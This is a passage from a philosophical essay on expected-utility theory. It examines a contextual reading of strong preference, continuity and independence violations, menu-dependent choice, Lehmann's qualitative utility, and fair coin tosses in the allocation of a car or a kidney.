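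A minimum of zero keeps ties transitive, because two ratios of zero add up to zero. A higher minimum would be more realistic, but ties would then not always be transitive, as with Luce's cups of coffee. Suppose a preference counts as strong only if it is at least 0.001 times as strong as the strongest preference, and she prefers dark green socks to mid-green and mid-green to light green, each with a ratio of 0.0006. Both pairs would count as tied, but she would strongly prefer dark green to light green, with a ratio of 0.0012. Because these ties are not transitive, no VNM utility function could represent them.

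If an agent satisfies continuity on a finite context, all her preferences in that context are strong and the contextual reading changes nothing. As Shakerinava and colleagues observe, she then needs only one level of utility, the leading component. An agent who would accept a one-in-two-million risk of death for green socks strongly prefers them, even if the preference may seem silly compared with her life. The contextual reading matters only for agents who violate continuity, and it gives no one else a reason to disregard small preferences.

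### Contexts with no strongest preference

Everything so far assumes a finite context. If a context contains infinitely many outcomes, there may be no strongest preference to compare the others with.

Suppose a person's utility equals the number of years she lives, and the context includes immediate death and every finite lifespan. Her preference for two years over one is 1/N the size of her preference for N years over immediate death, and this ratio approaches zero as N grows. If a strong preference must keep some fixed minimum ratio to every other preference in the context, then none of her preferences is strong.

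On the definition above, it is strong. Let r be immediate death and s be N years. She prefers the side with two years if

(1−e) × 2 > (1−e) × 1 + e × N,

and this holds for every e below 1/(N+1). The longer the life that s offers, the smaller e must be, but there is always a small enough one. The definition allows this because it lets e depend on r and s. On a finite context the distinction makes no difference, since any e below d/(d + D) works for every r and s at once.

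The definition by sacrifice fits the utility theorem better. This person satisfies all the VNM axioms for lotteries with finitely many prizes, and her expected number of years represents her preferences. If we required a fixed minimum ratio, she would be VNM-indifferent among all lotteries, even though her VNM utility function gives them different values. The problem does not arise if utility is bounded. For example, if N years have utility N/(N+1), there is still no longest life, but we can compare every preference with the upper bound of 1.

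In other infinite contexts, the definition by sacrifice leaves no strong preferences either. Herzberg's military commander ranks saving manpower above any quantity of supplies, and victory above both. Suppose this series never ends, so that for every outcome there is another that outranks it completely. This is consistent with order and independence. McCarthy and colleagues prove that the levels of a complete preference can have any order type, including one without a top. For any two lotteries p and q with finitely many prizes, we can choose an s that outranks everything in both, so even the smallest chance of s outweighs a preference for p over q. None of the commander's preferences are therefore strong, and his VNM utility function for the whole context is constant.

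A finite context always has a top level, unless the agent is indifferent among all its outcomes. If we let e depend on r and s, the proof above also works for an infinite context with a top level, as long as the lotteries have finitely many prizes.

### What kind of tie this is

Two options that are VNM-indifferent on the contextual reading have the same expected v, so these ties are transitive, unlike ties that come from incomparability or from differences too small to notice. Mixing also preserves them, because replacing green socks with red in any lottery over the context does not change its expected v. So these ties sort lotteries into the kind of classes von Neumann and Morgenstern needed, and we can mix the classes without contradiction.

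But a slight improvement need not break such a tie, although it would break exact indifference. In the context with death and immortality, having no socks ties with having red ones. Improving "no socks" to "green socks" does not break the tie, and neither would any further improvement of this sort. An improvement that the agent strongly prefers does break it. For example, if the red socks come with a one-in-a-trillion chance of immortality, she strongly prefers them to the green ones.

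So this tie differs from all three kinds compared earlier. With respect to the agent's strong preferences, it is as orderly as exact indifference, but the agent can still have any number of lesser preferences among the tied options.

The gift-card experiments looked for ties by letting people tick several options, but the sock-chooser would tick only the green pair. Her choices between socks alone cannot show that she is VNM-indifferent between the two colours in a wider context. To test that, we would have to offer her green socks with some added risk of death. Even then, no finite number of refusals would establish indifference, because someone who refuses a risk of one in a million might accept one in a billion. A single acceptance would show that her preference is strong.

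### Strong preferences without a well-behaved background

The proof that strong preferences satisfy the VNM axioms assumes an underlying preference that satisfies order and independence throughout. This version of the reading fits the agent in Academian's Big and Small contexts, who maximises expected utility for the Big context and uses the Small one to break ties. It also suits those who see independence as the essence of expected utility and continuity as a technical convenience, a view that McCarthy and colleagues describe sympathetically.

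When introducing the reading, however, Academian proposes the four VNM axioms (counting completeness and transitivity separately) as axioms for strong preference. Taken literally, this is a different, more permissive theory, because it requires only an agent's strong preferences to satisfy the axioms.

Aumann's cocoa drinker has incomplete underlying preferences, so the proof does not apply to her. But suppose the context also includes death and immortality, which matter infinitely more to her than drinks and which she can weigh against each other. All the drinks then tie, and her strong preferences can satisfy every axiom.

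The permissive theory does not help her in a context that contains only drinks. She strongly prefers a lottery with a 55% chance of tea and a 45% chance of coffee to one with a 50% chance of each, but has no strong preference between either lottery and cocoa, so her ties are not transitive. The contextual reading makes incompleteness harmless when it concerns minor matters, but the theorem still does not apply to someone whose most important preferences are incomplete.

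The permissive theory even allows preferences that go in a circle. Imagine someone who prefers green socks to red, red to blue and blue to green, but would accept no risk of death for any colour. The usual objection is that she could be exploited like the traveller who pays for swaps that lead back to her first city. But if a trader charges a penny for each swap of socks, and she strongly prefers having the penny, she will refuse to trade, because the colours tie and the penny makes a difference. The trader can lead her in circles only by charging her in things that are as minor to her as the colours. She would still lose those things for nothing, so the argument for transitivity keeps some force, but she would not lose anything important in the context.

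Continuity of strong preference is a theorem when the underlying preference is well-behaved, but in the permissive version it has to be assumed again. A defender of the permissive version therefore has to explain why a rational agent's strong preferences should satisfy continuity, completeness and independence. Academian does not give a separate argument for each of these.

The result about enlarging a context holds in both versions, provided that strong preference, as defined, satisfies the VNM axioms in both contexts. A strong preference in the larger context is also strong in the smaller one, because the smaller context offers fewer choices of r and s. Suppose that adding a plane crash to the context moved the traveller's utility for Bangkok from 0.75 to 0.6 on the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In the larger context she would then strongly prefer a 70% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam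 otherwise, to Bangkok. She would have to have the same strong preference in the smaller context, but there she strongly prefers Bangkok. So Bangkok must stay at 0.75, unless all three cities become VNM-indifferent. The same argument rules out every other partial change.

### Back to the socks

The objection was that anyone who refuses all risk of death for green socks must count as indifferent to their colour. On the contextual reading, she is VNM-indifferent only in a context that includes death, which means only that she refuses the risk. She can still take the green pair every morning, and her VNM utility for green is higher in a context that contains only socks.

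Lehmann's surgery patient also fits this interpretation. His remaining weeks and immediate death have the same utility in a context that includes a long life, but he can still prefer the weeks to immediate death if surgery is unavailable.

On this reading, some of a person's reasonable preferences may violate continuity, and the theorem is applied only to the others. The drawback is that the utility function for the wider context no longer predicts which socks she will pick. To predict that, we need her second utility function or a VNM utility function for a narrower context.

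It also won't change the mind of someone like Liron, who commented on Academian's post that values that violate continuity are irrational because they make an agent a less effective optimiser. The definition shows how an agent could coherently have such values and still have a VNM utility function, but not whether she ought to have them.

Some people who refuse small risks do not fit the contextual reading. In Stefánsson's example with ten outcomes, a person would accept some risk of catastrophe to move from O₃ to O₁₀, but none to move up a single place. If a VNM utility function represented her strong preferences, it would have to give neighbouring outcomes the same value all the way from O₃ to O₁₀. O₃ and O₁₀ would then have the same value, and she would have to refuse a risk that she in fact accepts. The contextual reading works for the sock-chooser because she refuses to risk her life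 for any improvement in her socks, however many small steps it contains.

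## Whether the set of outcomes stays fixed or changes with each choice

Whether a preference counts as strong depends on which outcomes are in the context. Academian defines strong preference for a "given context" without saying how that context is chosen. In the example with socks and ice cream, the lists of outcomes are fixed in advance. But it would also be natural to choose a new context for each comparison, or to base the context on the options on offer.

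### Reading the context off each comparison

Suppose that when the agent compares two lotteries, the context is the set of outcomes with positive probability in at least one of them. This seems to suit the sock-chooser. When she compares green socks with red, death is not in the context, so her second utility, u₂, determines her preference, and she strongly prefers green.

Now let G be an even gamble between immortality and death. When she compares G with green socks, the context contains immortality, death and green socks, and its leading component is u₁. Green socks and G both have an expected u₁ of 0, so they tie. G ties with red socks for the same reason. But green still beats red, so ties are no longer transitive. No utility function can represent this pattern, because it would have to give G the same number as both green socks and red socks while giving green a higher number than red.

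Independence fails as well. If we mix green socks and red socks each half-and-half with G, both mixtures may end in immortality or death, so they tie even though she prefers green to red. Adding a one-in-a-trillion risk of death to both options would have the same effect. Her taste in colours would then count only if nobody had listed such a shared risk.

The ties between options, not the strong preferences, make her exploitable. Each strong preference is also an underlying preference, whatever the context, so the strong preferences cannot form a cycle unless her underlying preferences do. But if she is willing to swap any two tied options, a trader can exchange her green socks for G and then, before anyone plays the gamble, exchange G for red socks. She will gladly give up the red socks for a 90% chance of green socks and a 10% chance of none, which is worth 1.8 on u₂ instead of 1. She started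 with green socks for certain and now has only a 90% chance of them.

These ties look like incomparability. Having no socks also ties with G, and improving "no socks" to "red socks", or red to green, does not break the tie. Similarly, the graduate's raises did not settle her choice between law and the cello. But the sock-chooser's underlying preferences are complete. She ranks G below red socks and level with having no socks.

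### Letting the menu set the context

The menu is the set of options the agent can choose from. Suppose the outcomes on the menu form the context, and she may pick any option unless she strongly prefers another on the menu. From {green, red} she must pick green. From {green, red, death} she may pick either colour, because u₁ is now the leading component and it ranks both colours equally and above death. Adding death, which she would never choose, makes the red socks acceptable even though the green pair is still available.

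This violates a well-known condition on choice. Let C(A) be the set of options that an agent finds acceptable from menu A. The condition is that if B is part of A, then

B ∩ C(A) ⊆ C(B).

An option that is acceptable from a large menu is also acceptable from any smaller menu that still includes it. Similarly, if the tallest pupil in a school is in the chess club, that pupil is the tallest in the club. The economist Amartya Sen called this condition property α. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, traces it to a postulate of the statistician Herman Chernoff, with a precursor in Nash's work.

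According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, anyone who picks unbeaten options under one fixed preference relation without cycles satisfies α. If nothing on the large menu beats red socks, nothing on the smaller menu does either, because everything on the smaller menu is also on the large one. So no single preference relation can explain the choices of an agent whose context is her menu.

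Tyson describes agents who choose in this way for a psychological reason. His subject is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough. In Tyson's model, a person who perceives a preference when facing a large menu also perceives it when facing any smaller menu that contains both options. The reverse need not hold, because extra options can make a problem too complex to take in. Any preference that is strong in a large menu is also strong in a smaller one. Tyson's results therefore imply that the menu-set agent satisfies a different condition, strong expansion. When her menu grows, either all the options she found acceptable before remain acceptable, or none of the old options is acceptable.

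Frick (2016), in *Monotone threshold representations*, presents a similar model. The agent has a single utility function and may choose any option whose utility is within a certain threshold of the highest on the menu. Adding options to the menu can raise the threshold but never lower it. Suppose green socks have utility 2, red socks 1 and death −10. The model matches the sock-chooser's choices if the threshold is 0 for the menu of two, so that only green can be chosen, and 1 for the menu of three, so that either colour can be.

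Both models describe people with limited attention or judgement. The sock-chooser can see the difference between green and red just as clearly when death is among the possible outcomes, so she does not have this excuse.

### The last apple

Violating α is not always a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna can have an apple or nothing for dessert. The apple is the last piece of fruit in the basket, so she politely takes nothing. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. She therefore picks the apple from {apple, nothing, orange} but not from {apple, nothing}.

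The entry lists three kinds of exception that Sen raised. In one, which includes Erna's case, an option's position among the others matters. In another, the menu carries information. Someone may accept a friend's offer of tea instead of going home, but leave in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. In the third, an option matters because a person is free to reject it, as someone can fast only if there is food to refuse. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) adds that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. Erna might be happy to eat the last apple if her host put it on her plate.

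Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. If that is right, the violation of α is not enough to fault the menu-set agent, and we also have to ask what she wants. She wants green socks more than red, and the presence of death on the menu does not make green socks less attractive, tell her anything about the socks or make it rude to take the better pair. Erna can explain why the orange matters, but the menu-set agent has no explanation of this sort for why death should make her content with red.

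In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) make the difference precise by explaining choices in terms of the properties an agent cares about and her preferences over bundles of those properties. Their Polite Pauline always cares about the same things, the size of a fruit and whether it is polite to take it. The menu affects her choice only because it affects which fruits are polite to take. Chocoholic Coco cares about different things on different menus. He normally takes any fruit, but the smell of a chocolate-covered one makes him hungry, and then he takes the largest. Dietrich and List suggest that caring about one's relation to the menu is often a sophisticated form of rationality, whereas shifts in what a person cares about often reflect bounded rationality.

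The menu-set agent is closer to Coco, because she stops caring about colour when death appears. But she becomes less selective when her menu grows, while Coco becomes more selective. Coco would take a small apple or a big one, but once a chocolate-covered pear is added, only the big apple will do. His choices satisfy α but violate a companion condition, property β, which requires that if two options are both acceptable from one menu, then a larger menu leaves either both acceptable or neither.

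We can also defend Erna by describing her options more fully. Taking the last piece of fruit and taking an apple while leaving an orange are different outcomes, so the apple is not the same option in her two menus, and α does not apply. Dietrich and List resist this move as a general policy, because in a clear sense it is the same apple. But the fuller description fits the utility theorem, where an outcome is a complete result and may include having been rude. To defend the sock-chooser this way, we would have to distinguish red socks chosen when death was available from red socks chosen when it wasn't, and she does not care about that difference.

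Someone could instead deny that rationality requires α. *Rational choice* proposes a test that implies neither α nor β. A person passes if every outcome she might reach through a sequence of decisions is one she would have accepted in a single choice among all the outcomes available in the sequence. The menu-set agent passes when the decisions are a series of swaps. She never exchanges an option for one with a lower value on the leading component of the full menu, so she ends with something she would have accepted from the full menu. Even the trader's victim passes, because a 90% chance of green socks ties with everything else on a menu that includes G. But the test compares her choices only with one another, so it does not count against her that she prefers green socks and could have had them for nothing.

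### Letting the underlying preference choose

The remedy is to let the agent's underlying preference, including her tie-breaking, determine what she picks, and to use a VNM utility function only to describe which of her preferences are strong in a stated context. Academian's agent with a Big and a Small utility function already works this way.

The sock-chooser then takes green socks from {green, red} and from {green, red, death}. Her underlying preference is complete and transitive, so her choices satisfy both α and β. She refuses to swap her green socks for G, which she likes no better than no socks, so the trader's scheme fails at the first step.

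Whoever reports her utilities now chooses the context. An economist who studies clothing can leave out death, which a doctor must include. Their choosing different contexts doesn't imply that she would choose differently, but each must use the same context for all the lotteries compared. Green beats red in the narrow context, and green ties with G in the wide one. The intransitive pattern arose from combining statements that belong to different contexts. A fixed context can change the VNM utilities only by leaving preferences out of the report, unlike models in which the range of outcomes rescales utility.

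The remedy requires an underlying preference that always leaves at least one option unbeaten. The person who prefers green socks to red, red to blue and blue to green has no unbeaten option when a drawer holds all three. Aumann's cocoa drinker, whose preferences are incomplete, can still choose, but her choices satisfy α and violate β. Offered cocoa or a lottery with an even chance of tea or coffee, she may take either. If a second lottery with a 55% chance of tea is added, it beats the first lottery but not cocoa, so she may still take cocoa but not the first lottery.

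### Lehmann's qualitative utility

Lehmann, who described the surgery patient, has a complete theory in which small matters count in some lotteries but not in others, and indifference is still transitive. In his main example, one lottery offers a week in Hawaii with probability p and otherwise nothing. A second offers the same chance of Hawaii, with a copy of your favourite magazine as a consolation prize. You prefer the magazine to nothing, so independence requires you to prefer the second lottery. Lehmann thinks that a rational person could be indifferent, because people often buy a ticket with only the big prize in mind. He grants that not everyone ignores the smaller prizes, since real lotteries often offer them.

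A third lottery offers a trip to Paris with probability p and otherwise nothing. Suppose that, after long thought, you are indifferent between Paris and Hawaii. Independence then requires you to prefer the Hawaii lottery with the magazine to the Paris lottery. Lehmann finds it unreasonable that a magazine should outweigh that deliberation. Others have used similar cases to argue that indifference is not transitive. On their view, the Paris lottery ties with each Hawaii lottery, even though one Hawaii lottery is better than the other. Lehmann keeps transitivity by letting all three tie.

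His utilities may be infinite or infinitesimal, but probabilities remain ordinary numbers. For utilities x and y that are not negative, x is "qualitatively larger" than y when

(x − y)/x

is positive and not infinitesimal. The agent prefers one lottery to another only when its expected utility is qualitatively larger. Let nothing have utility 0, the magazine 1 and Hawaii an infinite number ω, and let p be 1/100. The first lottery is worth ω/100 and the second ω/100 + 0.99. The difference is infinitesimal relative to the total, so the lotteries tie. On its own, the magazine beats nothing, since (1 − 0)/1 = 1.

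The difference has to be measured relative to the amounts compared. If ε is infinitesimal, ε + ε² exceeds ε² by only an infinitesimal amount, but Lehmann counts it as qualitatively larger because it is infinitely many times as large.

Ties are transitive. Two utilities tie when the smaller divided by the larger is within an infinitesimal of 1. Suppose x is qualitatively larger than y and z lies between them. If z tied with both, z/x and y/z would each be within an infinitesimal of 1, and so would their product, y/x. Then x would tie with y, which contradicts the assumption, so z cannot tie with both. The same holds when z is not between them. If z is at least as large as x, it is qualitatively larger than y, and if z is no larger than y, x is qualitatively larger than z.

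### When one prize overrides another

Lehmann's axioms use the idea that one lottery "overrides" another. p overrides q when p ≻ q and, for every q′ worse than q and every λ strictly between 0 and 1,

λq + (1−λ)p ~ λq′ + (1−λ)p.

When p overrides q, as Hawaii overrides the magazine, someone who might have won p does not care whether the other prize is q or something worse.

The order axiom is unchanged. Independence has an added condition: if p ≻ q and r does not override p, then λp + (1−λ)r ≻ λq + (1−λ)r. The first half of continuity is also unchanged, so if p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is better than q. The second half, that some mixture of p and r is worse than q, holds only when p does not override q. For the surgery patient, a long life overrides a few remaining weeks, so he can prefer surgery at any positive chance of success.

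Lehmann proves that, with finitely many outcomes, preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if non-negative utilities of his kind represent them. The proof sorts lotteries into classes whose members do not override one another. All the VNM axioms hold within each class, so each class has an ordinary utility function. Lehmann multiplies the function for the top class by 1, the next by ε, the next by ε² and so on. In effect, the most important prize a lottery can yield sets its context. This context depends only on the lottery, not on the pair or menu in which it appears, so the agent has one complete and transitive ranking and her choices satisfy α.

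Lexicographic utility lets the magazine break the tie between two equal chances of Hawaii, whereas Lehmann wants such side issues not to matter. A lexicographic ranking that satisfied all his axioms would also satisfy continuity. His theory has a technical advantage when agents must supply their own probabilities, because these are still single numbers, while Irving LaValle and Fishburn needed matrices for the lexicographic case.

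The theory fits the sock-chooser less well than it fits the patient. Utilities are non-negative, so death has a utility of at least 0, and if she refuses every risk of death for better socks, the utility of red socks must be infinitely far above that of death. Suppose red socks have utility ω and green socks ω + 1. The difference is infinitesimal relative to ω + 1, so she is indifferent between the colours even when death is not a possibility. The contextual reading was meant to avoid describing her this way. The half of the continuity axiom that the theory keeps leads to the same result, because if she preferred green to red and red to death, she would have to accept some risk of death to get green instead of red.

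Negative utilities can avoid this. Lehmann uses them to represent a version of the maximin rule, which compares lotteries by their worst outcomes and then by the probabilities of those outcomes. If death has utility −1, red socks −ε and green socks −ε², the sock-chooser prefers green to red, refuses any risk of death to get it, and ignores colour when both options carry the same risk.

But when a context contains both immortality at ω and death at −ω, two tied options may not stay tied after each is mixed with the same third outcome. Suppose green socks have utility 2 and red socks have utility 1. An even chance of immortality or green socks has expected utility ω/2 + 1, and the same gamble with red socks has ω/2 + 1/2, so they tie. If each is mixed with a one-third chance of death, the infinite parts cancel, leaving 2/3 and 1/3, so the green version is now better. Lehmann proves that this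 cannot happen with non-negative utilities and leaves the general case to later work.

His opening example is also less persuasive than it looks. If Hawaii is worth infinitely more than a magazine, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of Hawaii is better than a certain magazine. Few people who ignore consolation prizes would agree with that. The theory also sometimes lets a slight improvement settle a choice that calls for careful deliberation. If the chance of Hawaii rises by one in a million, the Hawaii lottery becomes better than the Paris lottery.

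Before the draw, a seller can also ask Lehmann's agent to give up the magazine, her consolation prize, for nothing in return, and she has no reason to refuse. If she then fails to win the trip, she prefers the magazine to nothing, so the seller can sell it back to her. An agent who lets her underlying preference break ties would have kept the magazine.

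## Fair coin tosses and the independence axiom

Academian devised the contextual reading for preferences that violate continuity, but also uses it to defend independence. The apparent counterexample is a parent who has one car to give to either her son or her daughter. She is indifferent between the two, but would rather toss a fair coin than simply give the car to either of them. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used the same pattern of preferences against Harsanyi's derivation of utilitarianism. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a version in which a mother has a single treat.

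Let S be the son getting the car, D the daughter getting it, and F the coin toss, ½S + ½D. S is the same lottery as ½S + ½S. If S ~ D, independence lets us replace one ½S with ½D, which gives F, so S ~ F. Equivalently, u(F) is the average of u(S) and u(D), so it cannot be higher than both.

The usual argument for independence is that the prizes in a lottery are mutually exclusive. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, but nobody receives two prizes from one lottery, so one prize can't make another more valuable. Fishburn and Wakker find this idea in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, and Samuelson came to accept the axiom because of it. He wrote that either heads or tails must come up, so what would have happened on tails should not "contaminate" the choice of what happens on heads.

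In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) reply with the example of a hospital that has one kidney and two patients with equal need and equal rights to it. One patient gets the kidney and the other dies. Most people would find this less bad if a fair lottery, such as a coin toss, had decided, because the patient who died would at least have had a chance. So what would have happened on tails can matter even when the coin lands heads.

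### The contextual answer

On the contextual reading, S ~ D ~ F means only that the parent has no strong preference among the three. If the context includes death, she may toss the coin as long as she would not accept any added risk of death to do so. Academian rightly calls this a weak demand.

In a context that contains only cars, the axiom requires more. Academian's example is a gamble F′ that gives the car to the son with probability 0.49, to the daughter with probability 0.49 and to neither with probability 0.02. Let u(S) = u(D) = 1, and let the outcome where neither child gets the car have utility 0. Then F′ is worth 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, so she must strongly prefer a sure gift to either child. The same is true for any positive probability e that neither gets the car, because the gamble is then worth 1 − e.

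The tie between S and D means that she would not give up any chance of a car to favour one child over the other. She could still be willing to give up some chance of a car to treat them equally, and only independence rules this out. So Academian is not quite right that preferring F′ would contradict what it means for S and D to tie.

Some parents do fit the answer. Suppose a parent ranks lotteries first by the total chance that one of her children gets the car, and breaks ties in favour of the smaller gap between the children's chances. From best to worst, she ranks the options like this:

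| Lottery | Total chance of a car | Gap between the children's chances |
|---|---|---|
| Fair toss (F) | 1 | 0 |
| Sure gift to either child (S or D) | 1 | 1 |
| Toss with a 2% chance of no car (F′) | 0.98 | 0 |

She prefers the toss to a sure gift, but she would not give up any chance of a car to have the toss. Her strong preferences depend only on the total chance of a car, which is an expected utility, so they satisfy every VNM axiom.

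However, her underlying preferences violate independence, and lexicographic utility cannot represent them. In any list of utilities, each entry for F is the average of the entries for S and D. At the first entry where S and D differ, F lies between them. If they never differ, F ties with both. Either way, F cannot rank above both, so Hausner's theorem rules out a preference for the toss, even as a tie-breaker.

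The contextual answer therefore needs the permissive version of the reading, which applies the axioms only to strong preferences. But Academian also appeals to Hausner's theorem to show how little changes when continuity fails, and that theorem assumes independence at every level, so a defender of the parent cannot rely on it. She has to assume that strong preferences satisfy independence, which the next parent denies.

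### A parent who would pay for fairness

Suppose another parent would accept a one-in-a-million chance that neither child gets the car in order to have a fair toss. For example, she might score each lottery by the total chance of a car minus a hundred-thousandth of the gap between the children's chances. A sure gift then scores 0.99999, and the toss with the one-in-a-million risk scores 0.999999. Her preference for the toss is strong even among cars, because she would give up some probability of a car for it. She strongly prefers F to both S and D, which tie, so no VNM utility function represents her strong preferences, and the contextual answer fails for her.

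Academian finds the demand on her reasonable, since she can flip "a mental coin", give the car to her son and favour her daughter on later occasions. But if the mental coin is fair, she has chosen the toss after all, and the question of how much she would pay for it remains. Later favours can compensate the daughter for not getting the car, but not a patient who has died because they didn't get a kidney.

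Adding death to the context would help only if she would accept no risk of death, however small, for a fair toss. That is hard to reconcile with giving her child a car, since cars are dangerous and a parent who gives one after thinking about this accepts some added risk of death for the sake of the car. If she would also trade a small chance of the car for a fair toss, it would be odd for her to refuse every risk of death for the toss. So her preference for a fair toss is probably strong in the larger context too.

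A defender of independence can try to show that the mother's preference for a coin toss over a sure gift will get her into trouble over time. Suppose she tosses the coin and it lands for her daughter. She can now give her daughter the car or toss again. If she acts on her preference each time, nobody ever gets the car. Machina answers that her son has already had a chance at the car, and that this still counts, so she has no reason to toss again. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues more generally that such arguments fail against people whose attitudes to uncertain prospects are among their ends, not just means to good outcomes.

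### Describing the outcomes more finely

Machina's answer suggests that "the daughter gets the car after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the daughter gets the car". The commenter Liron proposed handling the case this way from the start, assigning utility 10.1 to either child getting the car after a coin flip and 10 to either child getting it by the parent's arbitrary decision. The toss is then worth ½ × 10.1 + ½ × 10.1 = 10.1, which is more than the 10 from an arbitrary decision, and independence holds.

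This approach also defines exactly how much the parent values fairness, which Liron considered an advantage. If getting no car has utility 0, a toss with a chance e of no car has utility 10.1(1 − e), which exceeds 10 whenever e is below 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. The parent would accept the one-in-a-million risk but refuse Academian's gamble, whose 2% risk lowers its utility to 9.898. The approach also works for parents who strongly prefer the toss, for whom the contextual answer fails.

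Academian thinks this is the most natural repair but worries that it undermines the theorem, whose proof assumes that the agent doesn't care where the probabilities come from. The theorem requires her to rank every lottery over the outcomes. If "the son gets the car after a fair toss" is an outcome, one of those lotteries gives it with probability one. But a toss the son was certain to win would not be fair, so she cannot choose that lottery in advance, though she could learn afterwards that he had won a fair toss.

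Liron saw no need for the theorem's kind of randomness. The proposed utility function applies to whole stretches of future time, including how the parent's decision led to one child or the other getting the car. Academian granted that this was enough for making decisions, but wanted axioms that allowed it and still implied a theorem as strong as von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

A second paper by the same two philosophers makes the worry exact. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, define chance neutrality as the view that, once we know whether something happened, it does not matter how likely it was. They combine this with the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which tells us to be as confident of an outcome as its known objective chance. Let L be a lottery that gives outcomes A₁, …, Aₙ the chances α₁, …, αₙ. In the decision theory they use, the value of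 L is the average of the values of "A₁ and L", "A₂ and L" and so on, weighted by how confident we are of each outcome given L. Chance neutrality lets us replace the value of "A₁ and L" with the value of A₁. The Principal Principle makes the weights equal to the chances. The result is

V(L) = α₁V(A₁) + … + αₙV(Aₙ),

the expected-utility formula. Liron's parent accepts the second step and rejects the first, because her son's getting the car is worth 10.1 with the toss and 10 without it.

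Stefánsson and Bradley deny that rationality requires chance neutrality. In one of their examples, Bob's father decides to give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but he is outraged until his father agrees to toss a coin for it. Someone could object that Bob wants fair treatment and values the chance only as a means to it. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that having the chance is part of being treated fairly here, so his father could not have treated him fairly without giving him the chance.

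### What Bolker's theory offers and costs

Academian's preferred solution comes from the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, supplies mathematical foundations for a decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The agent ranks propositions, such as "the son gets the car after a toss", instead of lotteries. If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is

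U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The proposition that a toss decides who gets the car is true if either the son or the daughter gets it after a toss. If both outcomes have utility 10.1, so does the toss. The parent never has to consider a fair toss that her son is certain to win, because each proposition has the probability she actually gives it. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) explains that other theories attach outcomes to probabilities artificially, and so require people to rank gambles that could not exist, such as one in which a coin determines tomorrow's weather.

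In place of independence, Bolker has two weaker axioms. Averaging requires that if A ≻ B, then "A or B" ranks between them, and that if A ~ B, it ties with both. To test whether two equally good propositions A and B are equally probable, we can join each to a third proposition C that is better or worse than they are, and see whether "A or C" ties with "B or C". Impartiality requires the result to be the same for every such C. Averaging still rules out preferring the toss if we leave the toss out of the description of the outcomes. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, Jeffrey's theory can accommodate such preferences only because it does not require "Ann gets the kidney" and "Ann gets the kidney in a fair lottery" to be equally desirable.

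The drawback is that the theory fixes utilities and probabilities less tightly. Suppose someone's preferences fit a utility of 1 for a dry summer and −1 for a wet one, each with probability 1/2. If every prospect she ranks has a utility above −2, her preferences also fit a utility of 2/3 for a dry summer and −2 for a wet one, with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. The average is 0 in both cases, but 0 is halfway between the two summers on the first scale and three quarters of the way up on the second. Rescaling a VNM utility could not change this proportion. Academian thinks the benefit is well worth this drawback, and Broome notes that the drawback disappears if utilities have no upper or lower limit.

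The theory also has no complete outcomes. Bolker assumes that every proposition divides into more specific ones, so that "I have a swim" divides into swimming with and without cramp, and so on without end. The definition of strong preference over a finite set of outcomes would have to be reworked to apply here. The theory doesn't help the sock-chooser either. Death also divides into cases as improbable as we like, and adding a sufficiently improbable one to "green socks" barely lowers its utility. If green socks rank above red ones at all, they still do when some small risk of death is attached.

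A further objection is to the theory as a guide to decisions. Suppose you and your twin each choose between acting nice and acting nasty, and your twin usually does what you do. If both act nice, each gets 5, and if both act nasty, each gets 1. If only one acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. According to the theory, acting nice is worth close to 5 and acting nasty close to 1, because your act is evidence of your twin's. But whatever your twin does, you do better by acting nasty. Broome accepts that this counts against the theory as a guide to decisions, but not as an account of how good a prospect is. Learning that you were going to act nice would be good news. The parent's case does not raise this problem, because the toss causes one child or the other to get the car.

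### When a finer description is legitimate

If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, no preference can violate the axioms. A parent might prefer giving her son exactly a 37% chance of the car to every other arrangement, only because she likes the number. If we count getting or losing the car in a 37% lottery as a better outcome than getting or losing it in any other way, her preferences satisfy independence. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that John Broome, who defended finer descriptions in 1991, warned that using them without restriction would make decision theory trivial.

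Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The fair toss passes this test, because it gives the losing child a chance and the parent has reason to care about that, but the 37% lottery fails it. Under this remedy, we have to judge what someone may reasonably care about before we can apply the axioms and decide whether she has violated independence. The contextual reading does not need this judgement, since it depends only on what she would give up.

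Bradley and Stefánsson want the description of an outcome to explain what makes it fair, not just attach a label such as "fair". So they add propositions about what would have happened otherwise. The car going to the son is better if the daughter would have got it had the coin landed the other way. The same approach covers Allais's case, where winning nothing is worse if another choice would have guaranteed a prize. Allowing preferences to depend on what might have been therefore handles both fairness and regret, without a separate addition for each.

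### Liking uncertainty itself

Fairness is not the only reason to prefer a mixture to the things mixed. The commenter who raised this against Academian's example of nuclear war and asteroids, wedrifid, described a person who finds these three prospects equally good (with wedrifid's small quantity e set at 0.001):

| Nuclear war | Asteroids | No extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 60% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
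| 1% | 89.1% | 9.9% |

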